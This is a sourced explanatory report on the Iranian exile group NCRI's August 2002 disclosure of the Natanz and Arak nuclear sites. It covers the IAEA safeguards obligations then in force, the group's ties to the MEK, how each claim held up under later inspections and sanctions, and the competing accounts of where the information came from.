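# The 2002 exile disclosure of Iran's Natanz and Arak sites and the inspections that followed

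## Iran's obligations, the two sites and the exile group

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), a coalition of Iranian exiles, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asked Iran about the reports the following month, and its director general toured Natanz in February 2003. By November 2003 Iran had admitted to 18 years of undeclared work on enriching uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a background paper for the US Congress, dates the main concern about Iran's enrichment plants to that press conference and notes that some of the exiles' information later proved accurate.

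A state that kept a nuclear site secret from the inspectors did not necessarily break the rules, though, and the rules that applied to Iran in 2002 allowed considerable secrecy.

### What Iran had to report

Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to promise not to acquire them and to sign a safeguards agreement. Under that agreement, they report their nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA and let inspectors in. The inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they count and measure on site. Iran's safeguards agreement came into force in May 1974.

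Once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, the state must report any change in its stock to the agency, whether through import, production, loss or waste. It must also give advance notice of large imports. Iran later argued that it did not have to report smaller imports at all, but the agency rejected that reading.

The state must also hand over the design of any facility that will hold such material, so that inspectors can plan how to monitor it. Under the agreement, the design is due "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", and a technical annex sets the exact deadline. The annex in force for Iran from 1976 set it at 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). That was the agency's standard text until 1992, when its governing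 board asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the stricter rule only on 26 February 2003, four days after the director general's visit ended.

The 180 days were counted back from the arrival of the uranium, so Iran could dig the foundations, put up the halls and install the machines without telling anyone. Neither Natanz plant had reached its deadline by August 2002. On the schedule that Iranian officials gave in February 2003, the smaller plant would start up in June 2003, ten months after the press conference, and the larger one would not begin to take in centrifuges until early 2005.

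At Arak, the exiles had pointed to a plant for making heavy water. According to a footnote in the same IAEA report, such plants are not nuclear facilities under this kind of agreement, so Iran did not have to declare it at any stage. The agency did report breaches by Iran in June 2003, but these concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported, and the places where it had stored and processed that uranium.

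### Where the inspectors could go

The agency had been inspecting a range of Iranian facilities since the mid-1970s. Its inspectors had a right to enter those facilities, but not sites that Iran had not declared. The safeguards agreement let the agency ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but that needed Iran's consent unless the agency's board stepped in. A further agreement, called an Additional Protocol, would have given inspectors more information and let them into undeclared places, but Iran did not have one in force.

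In early 2003, for example, the agency wanted to visit a workshop in Tehran that belonged to a firm called Kalaye Electric, and to wipe surfaces there for traces of uranium, a technique called environmental sampling. Iran conceded that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but states do not have to declare such workshops, so the agency had to appeal to Iran's "stated policy of transparency". Iran at first refused, saying that such visits and samples were obligatory only under an Additional Protocol. It opened part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but by early June it had said only that it would consider the sampling.

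According to the Congressional Research Service, safeguards agreements empower the agency to detect undeclared nuclear work as well as the diversion of declared material. But inspectors who cannot go looking at undeclared places depend heavily on someone telling them where to look, and then on the state agreeing to let them in. So a tip, meaning unchecked information from outside about a possible violation, could matter a great deal in Iran's case.

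### How each site could lead to fuel or to a weapon

Natanz was for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 atoms. These atoms split easily enough to keep a chain reaction going in most reactors or in a bomb, but they make up only about seven in a thousand atoms of natural uranium. Almost all the rest are the heavier uranium-238.

Before uranium can be enriched, a conversion plant turns uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when warmed. Operators feed the gas into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators link many of them in cascades, where each machine passes its slightly richer gas to the next. Uranium enriched to around 4% uranium-235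 is low enriched uranium (LEU), the usual fuel for power stations. Above 20% it is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Some reactors also burn HEU, but at around 90% it is the classic material for a bomb.

A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel makes other governments nervous because the same machines can make weapons material, and most of the sorting is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach the 4% used in reactor fuel, the machines must remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving seven in 175. Removing only another 167 or so leaves seven in eight, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors can tell the two uses apart only by following what goes into the plant and what comes out.

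In February 2003 Iran told the agency that it planned to install about 1,000 centrifuges in the pilot plant at Natanz, where more than 100 casings were already in place, and over 50,000 in the commercial plant next to it.

Arak was part of a different, longer route to nuclear weapons material, one that uses heavy water. Heavy water is rich in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction in it. Heavy water absorbs far fewer, so a reactor filled with it can run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. Such a reactor is useful for research and for making medical isotopes, and Iran gave these purposes, along with training. But while the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which, like highly enriched uranium, is used in nuclear weapons.

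The plutonium in spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until the fuel is dissolved and the plutonium is chemically separated, a process called reprocessing. The Congressional Research Service judges that the spent fuel from Arak's reactor would have held plutonium well suited to weapons, but knows of no evidence that Iran has ever had a reprocessing facility. In 2002 Arak had no reactor either, and the plant under construction there would only make heavy water. Iran told the agency in May 2003 that it planned to start building a 40-megawatt reactor at Arak in 2004. Arak was therefore a weaker sign of a weapons effort than Natanz, because Iran still needed two large facilities, a reactor and a reprocessing plant, before it could use the heavy water to produce separated plutonium.

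### The NCRI and the MEK

The NCRI, the exile group that named these sites, had its own war with the Iranian government. It describes itself as an umbrella group for Iranian dissidents, with the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), or People's Mojahedin, as one of its members. The US government came to regard it as the MEK's political arm.

The MEK began in 1963 as a revolutionary movement against the shah, according to The Intercept's *Defectors Tell of Torture and Forced Sterilization in Militant Iranian Cult*. Middle East Eye's *Iran's MEK plots a US-backed path to power from exile in Albania* describes the early group as an Islamist-Marxist student militia. The group killed six Americans in Iran in the 1970s and helped bring down the shah in 1979, but lost the power struggle that followed. Ayatollah Khomeini's government declared it an enemy of the state. The Intercept reports that MEK operatives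 bombed a government building in the summer of 1981, killing more than 70 people.

In 1986, during the Iran-Iraq war, the MEK's leader Massoud Rajavi made a deal with Saddam Hussein, and thousands of members regrouped at Camp Ashraf in Iraq to fight on the Iraqi side. Two years later they advanced almost 200 kilometres into Iran with Iraqi air support, but were ambushed and lost thousands of fighters. Fighting for Iraq badly damaged the MEK's standing in Iran. A 1993 CIA paper, quoted by a US appeals court in *People's Mojahedin v. US Dept. of State & Albright* (1999), attributed the decline in the MEK's attacks inside Iran to government repression and the group's "lack of popular support".

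The United States listed the MEK as a foreign terrorist organisation in 1997. Two years later the State Department's *Designation of Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (1999) added "National Council of Resistance" to the MEK's aliases. A listing allows the government to freeze assets, bars members from entering the country and makes it a crime to support the group. The NCRI went to court, and in 2001 the judges ordered the department to give it a proper hearing. The department kept the listing "for now" while it reviewed the NCRI's evidence, and had not finished by August 2002. The exiles who briefed the press in Washington about Natanz therefore represented an organisation on the US terrorist list.

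Roberts (2004), writing for the appeals court in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, described how that review ended. Two weeks after the press conference, the FBI told the State Department that its investigators unanimously considered the NCRI an integral part of the MEK. They had searched a house in Falls Church, Virginia, in December 2001 and found the two groups' bank records and signed blank cheques mixed together, along with a chart of the "Iranian Resistance" that labelled the NCRI its political branch. Massoud Rajavi led both bodies, and the NCRI had chosen his wife Maryam as Iran's president-in-exile. The NCRI answered with numerous affidavits, but the court upheld the listing. The law let the judges decide only whether the government had enough evidence, not whether that evidence was true, so the ruling does not itself establish that the NCRI was part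 of the MEK. Still, the seized chart is hard to reconcile with the view that the NCRI is an umbrella group in which the MEK is only one member.

In mid-August 2003, a year after the press conference, Treasury agents closed the NCRI's office at the National Press Club in Washington and froze nearly $100,000, The Washington Times (2003) reported. They acted under the State Department's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(b) of Executive Order 13224* (2003), an order on terrorist financing that explicitly covered the NCRI's US office. Alireza Jafarzadeh, the group's representative in Washington, accused the department of "kowtowing" to Tehran, and a department spokesman denied any link with Iran policy. Some people wondered about the timing because Iranian negotiators had proposed in May to swap captured al-Qaeda operatives for MEK fighters, although the review of the NCRI's status had begun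 in 2001, the year before the press conference.

By then the MEK had lost its protector. When US forces invaded Iraq in 2003, they attacked the group's positions, then agreed to a ceasefire, disarmed its members and confined them to Camp Ashraf. Most moved to another camp near Baghdad in 2012, and the United States later helped resettle them in Europe, mainly in Albania.

The United States took the MEK and its aliases off the terrorist list on 28 September 2012. In the announcement, which the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reprinted, the State Department cited the group's renunciation of violence, the lack of any confirmed attack for more than a decade and its cooperation in closing Camp Ashraf. But officials told reporters that they did not see the MEK as a viable democratic opposition, and the department said it still had "serious concerns" about alleged abuse of members.

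RAND's *U.S. Handling of Mujahedin-E-Khalq Since U.S. Invasion of Iraq Is Examined* (2009) reports that many MEK members had come to Iraq on false promises, and that the leadership then took their passports and used beatings and imprisonment to keep them there. In 2020 The Intercept published accounts from six former members, some of them once senior, who described torture and forced separation from their families and said the leadership had ordered women to undergo sterilisation. The reporters could not confirm every part of these accounts. Before the article came out, Ali Safavi, an MEK official, dismissed it as a propaganda "hit piece" serving Iran's rulers. Tehran certainly gains from such stories, but RAND's study did not come from Tehran, and its account of confinement and coercion agrees with those of the former members.

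The group describes itself very differently. In its press material, NCRI-US (2025), the Washington office that the coalition has since reopened, calls the NCRI "Iran's parliament-in-exile" and says it is working for a democratic, secular and non-nuclear republic under Maryam Rajavi's ten-point plan. The office also says the MEK has a network inside Iran that reaches into the regime's institutions.

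When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Rajavi announced a provisional government. The MEK had spent heavily for decades to win over American politicians, according to Politico's *The Iranian exile group that played Washington for this moment* (2026), and some of them now promoted its cause. Some supporters had been paid. Middle East Eye cites financial disclosures showing that the former vice-president Mike Pence received $190,000 for one speech to the group in 2022. The analysts it interviewed thought the MEK, with about 3,000 members in a village outside Tirana, had little following in Iran and no realistic prospect of governing it, and Washington had not officially endorsed it. The NCRI still attracts prominent Europeans. Former European leaders and ministers joined Rajavi at a conference on 21 November, according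 to *European Leaders Back ‘Third Option’ for Iran* (Saadati, 2026), published on the NCRI's own website.

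## What the exiles announced on 14 August 2002

The NCRI's Washington representative gave reporters a briefing with many street addresses, company names and managers' names. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, Jafarzadeh (2002) credited the research to the NCRI's defence committee, with help from the MEK's command inside Iran. About a third of the posted text concerns Natanz and Arak. The rest covers other nuclear sites, Iran's alleged plans for a bomb, and its chemical and biological weapons.

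### The claims about Natanz and Arak

Jafarzadeh placed the first site on the old road between Kashan and Natanz, across from the village of Deh-Zireh, about 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan. He said the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the state body in charge of the nuclear programme, was building it under cover of a project to hold back the desert. Two construction firms had started work two years earlier and would finish the buildings in three months, after which the technical equipment would go in. AEOI head Gholamreza Aghazadeh came to Kashan every month to check on progress. Former prime minister Mir-Hossein Mousavi had visited in early August on behalf of the Supreme National Security Council, the government's top security body.

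Jafarzadeh said the secrecy had annoyed local officials. The site was in the Kashan governor's district, but the AEOI would not tell the governor's office what it was, and the two had quarrelled over it. A deputy governor of Isfahan province had come to see the project but could not get inside.

He also said that the AEOI had set up a front company, Kala-Electric, to handle the project's facilities. He gave its office address as 33 Fifteenth Street, Seyed Jamaleddin Asadabadi Avenue, Tehran, and named Dawood Agha-Jani as its director. Agha-Jani also headed the Natanz project. The company dealt with the AEOI only through Aghazadeh's office.

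Jafarzadeh said the AEOI had begun the older Arak project in 1996 at Khondab, choosing a site on the bank of the Qara-Chai river because making heavy water takes a lot of ordinary water. Security officials had told senior staff in the Arak governor's office not to reveal its location. The project's front company, Mesbah Energy, also had a Tehran address. Daryoush Sheibani ran the company, Behnam Asgarpour managed the site, and Mohammad Qannadi, the AEOI's deputy for fuel production, supervised the project. The state budget office did not oversee the spending, and the AEOI's own personnel office had no record of the project.

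### How the claims held up

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, was the first to publicly check the locations the exiles had given. In December 2002 it reported in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* that it had used the exiles' information to find both sites and had bought satellite images of them. The IAEA visited Natanz in February 2003, when Iran also confirmed that it was building the plant at Arak.

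The best check on the exiles' claims about people and companies is the sanctions that governments later imposed. The UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025) includes three of the men Jafarzadeh named, all added in December 2006. A European Union list from 2007 covers several of the companies. Neither list includes the evidence behind its entries, and the officials who drew them up could have read the exiles' briefing, so a match is good support for a claim but not fully independent proof.

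| Claim in August 2002 | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Secret nuclear site south-east of Kashan | Confirmed | Satellite images, then the IAEA's visit |
| Building work there began two years earlier | Probably too early | Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, dates the start to 2001 |
| Buildings to be finished in three months | Wrong for the larger plant | It was still under construction in February 2003 |
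| Desert-reclamation cover, quarrel in Kashan, Mousavi's visit | Never tested | The IAEA's 2003 reports do not deal with them |
| Kala-Electric worked for Natanz | Confirmed | Iran's account to the IAEA; European Union list |
| Kala-Electric's office address | Never tested | The IAEA's reports give no street address |
| Agha-Jani headed the Natanz project | Supported | UN list: head of the pilot plant |
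| Heavy water plant at Khondab, near Arak | Confirmed | Satellite images; Iran's statements to the IAEA |
| Work at Arak began in 1996 | Never tested | Iran dated its decision to build a reactor, not the plant, to the mid-1990s |
| Mesbah Energy worked for Arak | Supported | European Union list: provider for the Arak reactor |
| Sheibani ran Mesbah Energy | Unclear | UN list names a different director in 2006 |
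| Asgarpour managed the Arak site | Supported | UN list: operational manager, Arak |

Jafarzadeh's timetable for Natanz was more accurate than it looks in the table. By February 2003 the pilot plant was nearly complete and the first centrifuge casings were in place, roughly as he had forecast. Only the much larger plant next to it was far behind his schedule. The exiles' claim about Sheibani is harder to judge, because they could have had the wrong man or Mesbah Energy could easily have changed directors in four years. Qannadi is also on the UN list, but as the AEOI's vice president for research and development, which may mean only that he had changed jobs.

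The exiles were right to name Kala-Electric, which they presented as a cover for Natanz, but they understated its importance. The European Union lists the company as a supplier to the pilot plant and gives "Kalaye Electric" as another form of its name, so it is the same firm whose Tehran workshop the inspectors struggled to enter in 2003. Iranian officials told the IAEA in August 2003 that the country's centrifuge work had been concentrated at the workshop from 1997 to 2002, before it moved to Natanz.

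### What the exiles said Natanz was for

In his posted remarks, Jafarzadeh called Natanz a "nuclear facility" and spoke of "technical facilities" that would go into the buildings, but he did not state the site's purpose or mention enrichment, centrifuges or uranium. The best-known criticism of the briefing is nevertheless that the exiles misidentified Natanz.

Jafarzadeh evidently said more on the day than the posted text contains. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report from the following day, reports that NCRI officials described the site as "a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab". It also reports Jafarzadeh's explanation that heavy water could support reactors able to make material for weapons. Neither remark is in the posted text. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), dated 1 December,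 gives the purpose of Natanz as "the production of nuclear fuel and supplying the reactors".

Whether that was an error depends on what "fuel production" means. Making fuel for most power reactors takes several steps, including enrichment and, later, fabrication, which turns the uranium into pellets and rods for the reactor. A fabrication plant is much less worrying than an enrichment plant because it doesn't change the share of uranium-235 in the uranium.

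Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, has been the exiles' strongest critic. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded, he granted that they had correctly pointed to an undeclared nuclear facility but said they had got the details wrong, as people do when they pass on second-hand information. In *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007), he repeated that they had "misidentified the purpose" of the site. He credited Corey Hinderstein, then at the Institute for Science and International Security, with being the first to identify it publicly as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002. The institute had reported that the exiles called Natanz a "fuel fabrication facility", which it thought unlikely because the buildings in the images looked more like a centrifuge plant.

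The surviving record supports a milder criticism. The word "fabrication" appears in neither Al Bawaba's report nor the exiles' own two texts, so it may well be the institute's reading of "fuel production". Enrichment is one step in producing fuel, and Iran called the two plants the Fuel Enrichment Plant and the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant. A source who had learned only part of the official name could have reported a fuel plant in good faith. The "research lab" also had some basis, since Iran later told the IAEA that it had moved its centrifuge research to Natanz in 2002.

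Still, the exiles are unlikely to have known about the centrifuges and kept quiet, because they wanted to convince Washington that Iran was building a bomb, and an enrichment plant would have been their best evidence. By December they could report that Natanz had two large halls about eight metres underground, protected by 2.5 metres of concrete. For Arak they named the chemical process, in which water picks up deuterium from hydrogen sulphide gas, and gave the number of trays in each tower. Iran later named the same process to the IAEA. Yet the December text still described Natanz as a site for making reactor fuel. Most likely, the exiles had good information about the construction at Natanz but did not understand what would go inside.

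Later accounts have often credited the exiles with more than they announced. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, part of a timeline of warnings about an Iranian bomb, states that in August 2002 they announced an underground uranium enrichment facility at Natanz and a heavy water reactor at Arak. The posted remarks contain neither claim. Jafarzadeh correctly called Arak only a heavy water project.

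### The bomb, the scientists and the other weapons

Jafarzadeh's wider claims were much harder to check. He said that Iran had run nuclear projects for military purposes since 1983 and that, at its present speed, it would be able to carry out a nuclear test "in the next several years". Iran has not carried out a test in the 24 years since. This doesn't strictly refute him, because he forecast an ability rather than a test, but a forecast that loose is of little use to anyone deciding what to do. The IAEA reported in November 2003 that it had so far found no evidence tying Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme, but that, given Iran's record of concealment, it would need time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

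As support, he quoted a speaker at a recent closed session of the Supreme National Security Council as saying that a nuclear bomb was the best guarantee of the regime's survival. The posted text doesn't give the speaker's name or the date of the meeting. If genuine, the quotation would have been the most important item in the briefing, but without those details nobody outside the meeting could have checked it.

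He also named three foreign nuclear scientists, two Russians and a Ukrainian, whom Iran had supposedly hired as individuals. The IAEA's 2003 reports name no foreign scientists. In October 2003, Iran admitted that foreign experts had advised on parts of the Arak reactor's design, after first calling the design its own. That makes his general claim more plausible but does not confirm the three names.

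The list of active nuclear centres that followed contained little new information. The IAEA was already inspecting facilities at Bushehr, Isfahan and Tehran. Jafarzadeh wrongly called Saghand a research centre; the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks arms programmes, described it in 2003 as a uranium mine. A separate list of AEOI front companies was more informative. It included a firm called Kavoshyar, which Jafarzadeh said did all the purchasing for the AEOI's research centre. The European Union later described Kavoshyar as an AEOI subsidiary that had tried to buy glass fibres, vacuum furnaces and laboratory equipment for the nuclear programme.

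Natanz is missing from the list of active centres, although Arak, which was also unfinished, is on it. The list of front companies also leaves out Kala-Electric, which the exiles added only in December. Perhaps they had put the briefing together from several sources without fully reconciling them.

In the last part of the briefing, Jafarzadeh said that Iran held large stocks of nerve gas, had revived a chemical warfare brigade in the Revolutionary Guards, and produced more biological weapons than any other country in its region. The IAEA does not inspect for chemical or biological weapons, so its 2003 inspections did not test these claims. The accurate directions to Natanz are weak evidence for them, since they may have come from quite different sources.

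### What an inspector could act on

Some of what Jafarzadeh reported was visible from above. Natanz was a huge excavation, and Lewis wrote that American intelligence had watched Iran dig it. That December, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher described a service road and several small structures in the images (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). The exiles' later text gave the height of the towers at Arak as 48 metres, and the institute's analysts could recognise a heavy water plant from its appearance. The two locations alone do not show that the exiles had inside sources, because a government with satellites could also have known them. A private group with a limited budget for images, however, needed someone to tell it where to look.

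In his August remarks, Jafarzadeh did not say that any part of Natanz was underground, a detail that satellites could show. When the head of the IAEA raised the site with Iran in September 2002, he cited media reports from August and asked about a "large underground nuclear related facility". Either the exiles had mentioned aloud that the site was underground or the agency had other information.

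Satellites could not have picked up the desert-reclamation story, the quarrel in Kashan or Aghazadeh's monthly visits. The exiles needed a local official, a builder or perhaps just a well-informed neighbour for those. Few people outside the AEOI would know about Agha-Jani's two jobs or Arak's absence from the organisation's personnel records. But a foreign intelligence service might have learned these details by intercepting messages or following purchases, so even they do not show who supplied the claims.

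The quarrel in Kashan made the story more believable, but it was not something the IAEA could inspect. Details about places and companies were more useful, because the agency could ask to visit a place, question a company's managers or ask what the company had bought.

The company name, Kalaye Electric, turned out to be at least as valuable as the map directions. Natanz and Arak were the more spectacular finds, but Iran had not yet broken its reporting obligations at either site. It had done so at Kalaye Electric, as it later admitted, by testing centrifuges with uranium it had never reported. Satellite images would have given an analyst little reason to pick out one workshop in Tehran. The name gave inspectors a specific place to ask about and linked the workshop to Natanz.

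The exiles were slow to see this, and in August they offered only an office address. On 20 February 2003, the day before the IAEA's visit to Iran began, they held another press conference in Washington. Reuters, in *USA* (2003), reported their new claim that Iran had a centrifuge testing site at Ab-Ali, about 30 kilometres east of Tehran, disguised as a watch factory called Kala Electric. Baragona (2003), in the Voice of America report *IRAN / NUCLEAR (L-O)*, reported that Soona Samsami, speaking for the NCRI, said the site was officially registered as a watch factory. During the visit the IAEA asked Iran about possible enrichment at Kalaye Electric's workshop, citing "information in open sources". The agency's reports place that workshop in Tehran rather than Ab-Ali, so the exiles may have had the location slightly wrong, but the name they gave still led to the right company.

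It is less certain that the inspectors learned the name from the exiles. Christopher Ford wrote in a Hudson Institute paper that the request to see Kalaye Electric apparently rested on intelligence from one or more member states. Both accounts could be true. An agency may be unable to mention a secret tip from a government, but it can raise the subject once exiles have announced the name to the press.

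## Where the exiles' information came from: three accounts

People arguing about who "discovered" Natanz often treat three questions as one: who first knew about the site, who told the exiles, and who told the IAEA. These may well have different answers. American satellites could have detected the digging a year before the exiles heard of it, even if no American told them. Or the exiles' own contacts could have found the site without help, but later than several governments did.

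President George W. Bush gave the exiles their most valuable endorsement at a press conference on 16 March 2005, which some writers misdate to 2004. Asked about Europe's talks with Iran, he said that Iran's hidden programme had come to light "because a dissident group pointed it out to the world" (The White House, *President's Press Conference*, 2005). This credits the group with making the programme public, and even its critics accept that it did so first. Bush was briefly summarising the dispute and did not explain how the group had learned of the sites or what his own agencies had known by then.

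The exiles say the MEK's network inside Iran found the Natanz and Arak sites. Some American experts and officials say US intelligence found them first, and one of those experts thinks somebody leaked the findings. In a third account, Israeli intelligence passed the information to the exiles to keep its own role hidden.

### The MEK's network inside Iran

The exiles have attributed their information to their own sources inside Iran since August 2002, when Jafarzadeh credited the MEK's command there. In a Fox News interview (*Transcript*, 2007), James Rosen asked him how a group with so much less money than the US government could succeed where Washington had failed. Jafarzadeh replied that the NCRI had an extensive network in Iran that reached into the regime, and that satellites and intercepts were no substitute for people on the ground.

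Rosen then asked how the information left the country without American eavesdroppers intercepting it first. Jafarzadeh said this was the question Tehran most wanted answered, and did not answer it. He said that Iran had several times announced the arrest of the people behind the Natanz and Arak disclosures, but that these announcements were untrue and the exiles had published new information straight afterwards. The new information shows that the exiles still had some source, but it doesn't show that the people Iran had arrested were uninvolved.

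The NCRI has an interest in this account, because a network inside the regime suggests a following inside the country. The Middle East Forum's review of Jafarzadeh's book *The Iran Threat* treats the Natanz disclosure as one sign that the MEK still has supporters in Iran. That inference holds only if supporters in Iran supplied the information, which is disputed.

John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, also seemed to back the exiles' account. In 2007 he told the broadcaster PBS that "sources inside of Iran who are opposed to the regime" had revealed the enrichment work, and the NCRI issued a press release claiming credit. Lewis dismissed the comment as offhand and noted that Negroponte had become director only in April 2005. Like Bush, he may only have been describing who went public.

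Better evidence comes from Hassan Rouhani, an enemy of the MEK. *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005) is his unusually frank history of the affair, given as a speech to Iran's Supreme Cultural Revolution Council. He was then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and in charge of the nuclear negotiations. Iran Watch dates the speech to 1 November 2004, and an Iranian journal printed it the following September.

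Paul Kerr, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, quoted the passage about Natanz in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006). In it, Rouhani says that the MEK's people came and went in the area, realised that something was going on, got close to the site and took photographs. He says they also got information from individuals by telephone. But he calls the MEK one channel among several. He says that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy organisation were spying for other countries and photographed the digging and later stages of the construction, and that the West also had satellites.

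Rouhani had little reason to flatter the MEK, which Iranian officials call the *monafeqin*, or hypocrites. He was speaking to fellow officials, and it was embarrassing to admit that a banned group had photographed a secret site. His account also includes details, such as the telephone calls, that sound like an investigation's findings.

On the other hand, Rouhani took over the nuclear file only in autumn 2003, a year after the disclosure, so he was probably passing on what the security services had told him. If a foreign intelligence officer had met the exiles in Paris or Washington and told them to look near Natanz, those services might have seen the visits and the photographs without ever learning of the meeting. His account is therefore good evidence that the MEK had people working around the site, but much weaker evidence that the group found it by itself.

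Later in the same speech, Rouhani answered a council member who thought Iran should have done everything in secret. He said that had been the intention, but "the spies exposed it". "Spies" describes the foreign agents in the atomic energy organisation at least as well as it describes the MEK.

The network's later record also raises some doubt. According to Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel*, an IAEA official told Kerr in April 2005 that none of the NCRI's subsequent reports had led the agency to a smoking gun. One might expect a network with direct access to the nuclear programme to have done better. But Iran had probably tightened its security after 2002, and there may have been few undeclared sites as large as Natanz left to find.

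### What the Americans and the IAEA knew before August 2002

Within months of the press conference, officials told a reporter that they had known about both sites before the exiles went public. Mark Hibbs published the fullest version of their account on 23 December 2002 in the trade journal *NuclearFuel*, and Lewis reproduced the main paragraphs on Arms Control Wonk in 2006.

Western officials told Hibbs that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been studying the sites for about a year. Detailed satellite images and information about what Iran was buying had made the analysts steadily more confident that Natanz was a secret enrichment plant and that Arak would make heavy water. According to Hibbs's sources, the IAEA received a limited part of these findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites, about six months before the article. Officials in Vienna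 said the agency then assigned a handful of staff to examine the two locations on commercial satellite photographs.

If these dates are right, the United States had suspected Natanz since about the end of 2001, and the IAEA had the coordinates by about June 2002, some two months before the exiles spoke. Hibbs's sources were anonymous, and intelligence officials had strong reason to deny that an exile group had found the site first. But he was writing soon after the events, and he had sources both in the governments that held the intelligence and in the IAEA, which received it.

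But "about six months" is imprecise. Hibbs's article appeared more than four months after the press conference, so if the actual interval was four months, the coordinates would have come after the press conference.

IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei gave the earlier date some support. Associated Press (2002) reported in mid-December that he had learned of Iran's expanding nuclear facilities six months before, three months ahead of Iran's official notice in September. Because the September notice also anchors the date, a two-month error is less likely. Gareth Porter, a journalist who believes that Israel supplied the exiles' information, later wrote that ElBaradei had confirmed receiving the precise coordinates in June, but the Associated Press didn't mention coordinates or name a source.

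Despite its title, the IAEA web notice *Expert Team Appraises Transport of Radioactive Materials in UK* (2002) summarises a press briefing at which ElBaradei said that the recent reports about Iran had "not come as a surprise". He cited discussions with the Iranian authorities over the previous six months as the reason. By this account, the agency's early knowledge came at least partly from Tehran. ElBaradei may also have had intelligence from other governments and mentioned only the talks with Iran, since governments that share intelligence rarely want the recipient to advertise it. His statements make it likely that the IAEA knew something by June, but the evidence that it knew where to look still comes mainly from Hibbs's anonymous officials.

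If ElBaradei's staff had spent the summer looking at photographs of Natanz, they would have noticed two enormous pits. That would explain why he asked Iran in September 2002 about an underground facility, though Jafarzadeh's posted remarks did not mention that it was underground.

They would not have learned much about what was going into the buildings. A Vienna official told Hibbs that it would be "a number of years at least" before an enrichment plant could operate there. Another official worried that ElBaradei was taking a political risk by visiting, because the buildings might be empty and he wouldn't know what to tell the world afterwards. But a State Department official told Kerr in March 2003 that the IAEA's people were "taken aback" by how advanced the work was. The Americans either hadn't known how far Iran had got or hadn't told the agency.

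The IAEA had other sources on Iran too. Rouhani told the council that the agency turned out to know about most of the activities Iran had failed to report. China said it had already reported its joint projects with Iran, and Russia had reported its equipment sales. The agency had obtained a copy of a student dissertation connected with one secret test, and a scientist had described another project in an international journal. Rouhani did not say when the agency had learned this, so some of it may have arrived after August 2002. He also did not link any of it to the discovery of Natanz.

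Senior American officials publicly supported parts of Hibbs's account. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in a March 2003 interview that the United States had shared intelligence with the IAEA. In *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a speech at Georgetown University on 5 February, Director of Central Intelligence Tenet (2004) called it "flat wrong" to think that the Iranian opposition's reports "last year" had surprised American intelligence.

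George Tenet's remark is the firmest official statement on record, and both Lewis and Kerr cite it as evidence about Natanz. But Tenet spoke in February 2004, so "last year" meant 2003. He may have been referring loosely to August 2002, or he may have meant the exiles' later disclosures, such as the one about Kala Electric in February 2003. He added that he could not go into detail. He also had a reputation to protect, because most of the speech defended his agencies' work on Iraq, where the weapons they had described had not been found.

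Tenet's speech suggests one way the Americans could have learned about Iran's centrifuges. He said American spies had penetrated the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology on the black market, and that the network had offered its goods to Iran. Lewis connected this with Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which he read as confirming that US intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify its customers. Lewis thought this completed the explanation. An informant among the suppliers could have told Washington that Iran was buying centrifuge technology, but he is less likely to have known where Iran was digging, so analysts would still have needed satellite images to locate the sites.

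Bush's remark in March 2005 revived the argument. Officials told *Newsweek* that spring that the council's disclosure may have been new to the public, but that US agencies had reported the same information to policymakers well before. In a second article, in May, current and former national security officials extended this to "all the major revelations" that the MEK had claimed, and said the agencies had got them from other sources. These officials were also anonymous, and their claim is broad. But it matches what Hibbs had heard more than two years earlier, when officials had no remark by Bush to correct.

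The evidence makes it very likely that US intelligence knew about both sites before the exiles announced them, and fairly likely that the IAEA had their locations. Neither point establishes who told the exiles. Lewis believes that "someone leaked" the American findings to them at about the time the IAEA got its briefing, and that the exiles garbled what they heard. He does not name the leaker or cite any witness to a leak. His case rests on the timing and on the exiles' mistake about the purpose of Natanz.

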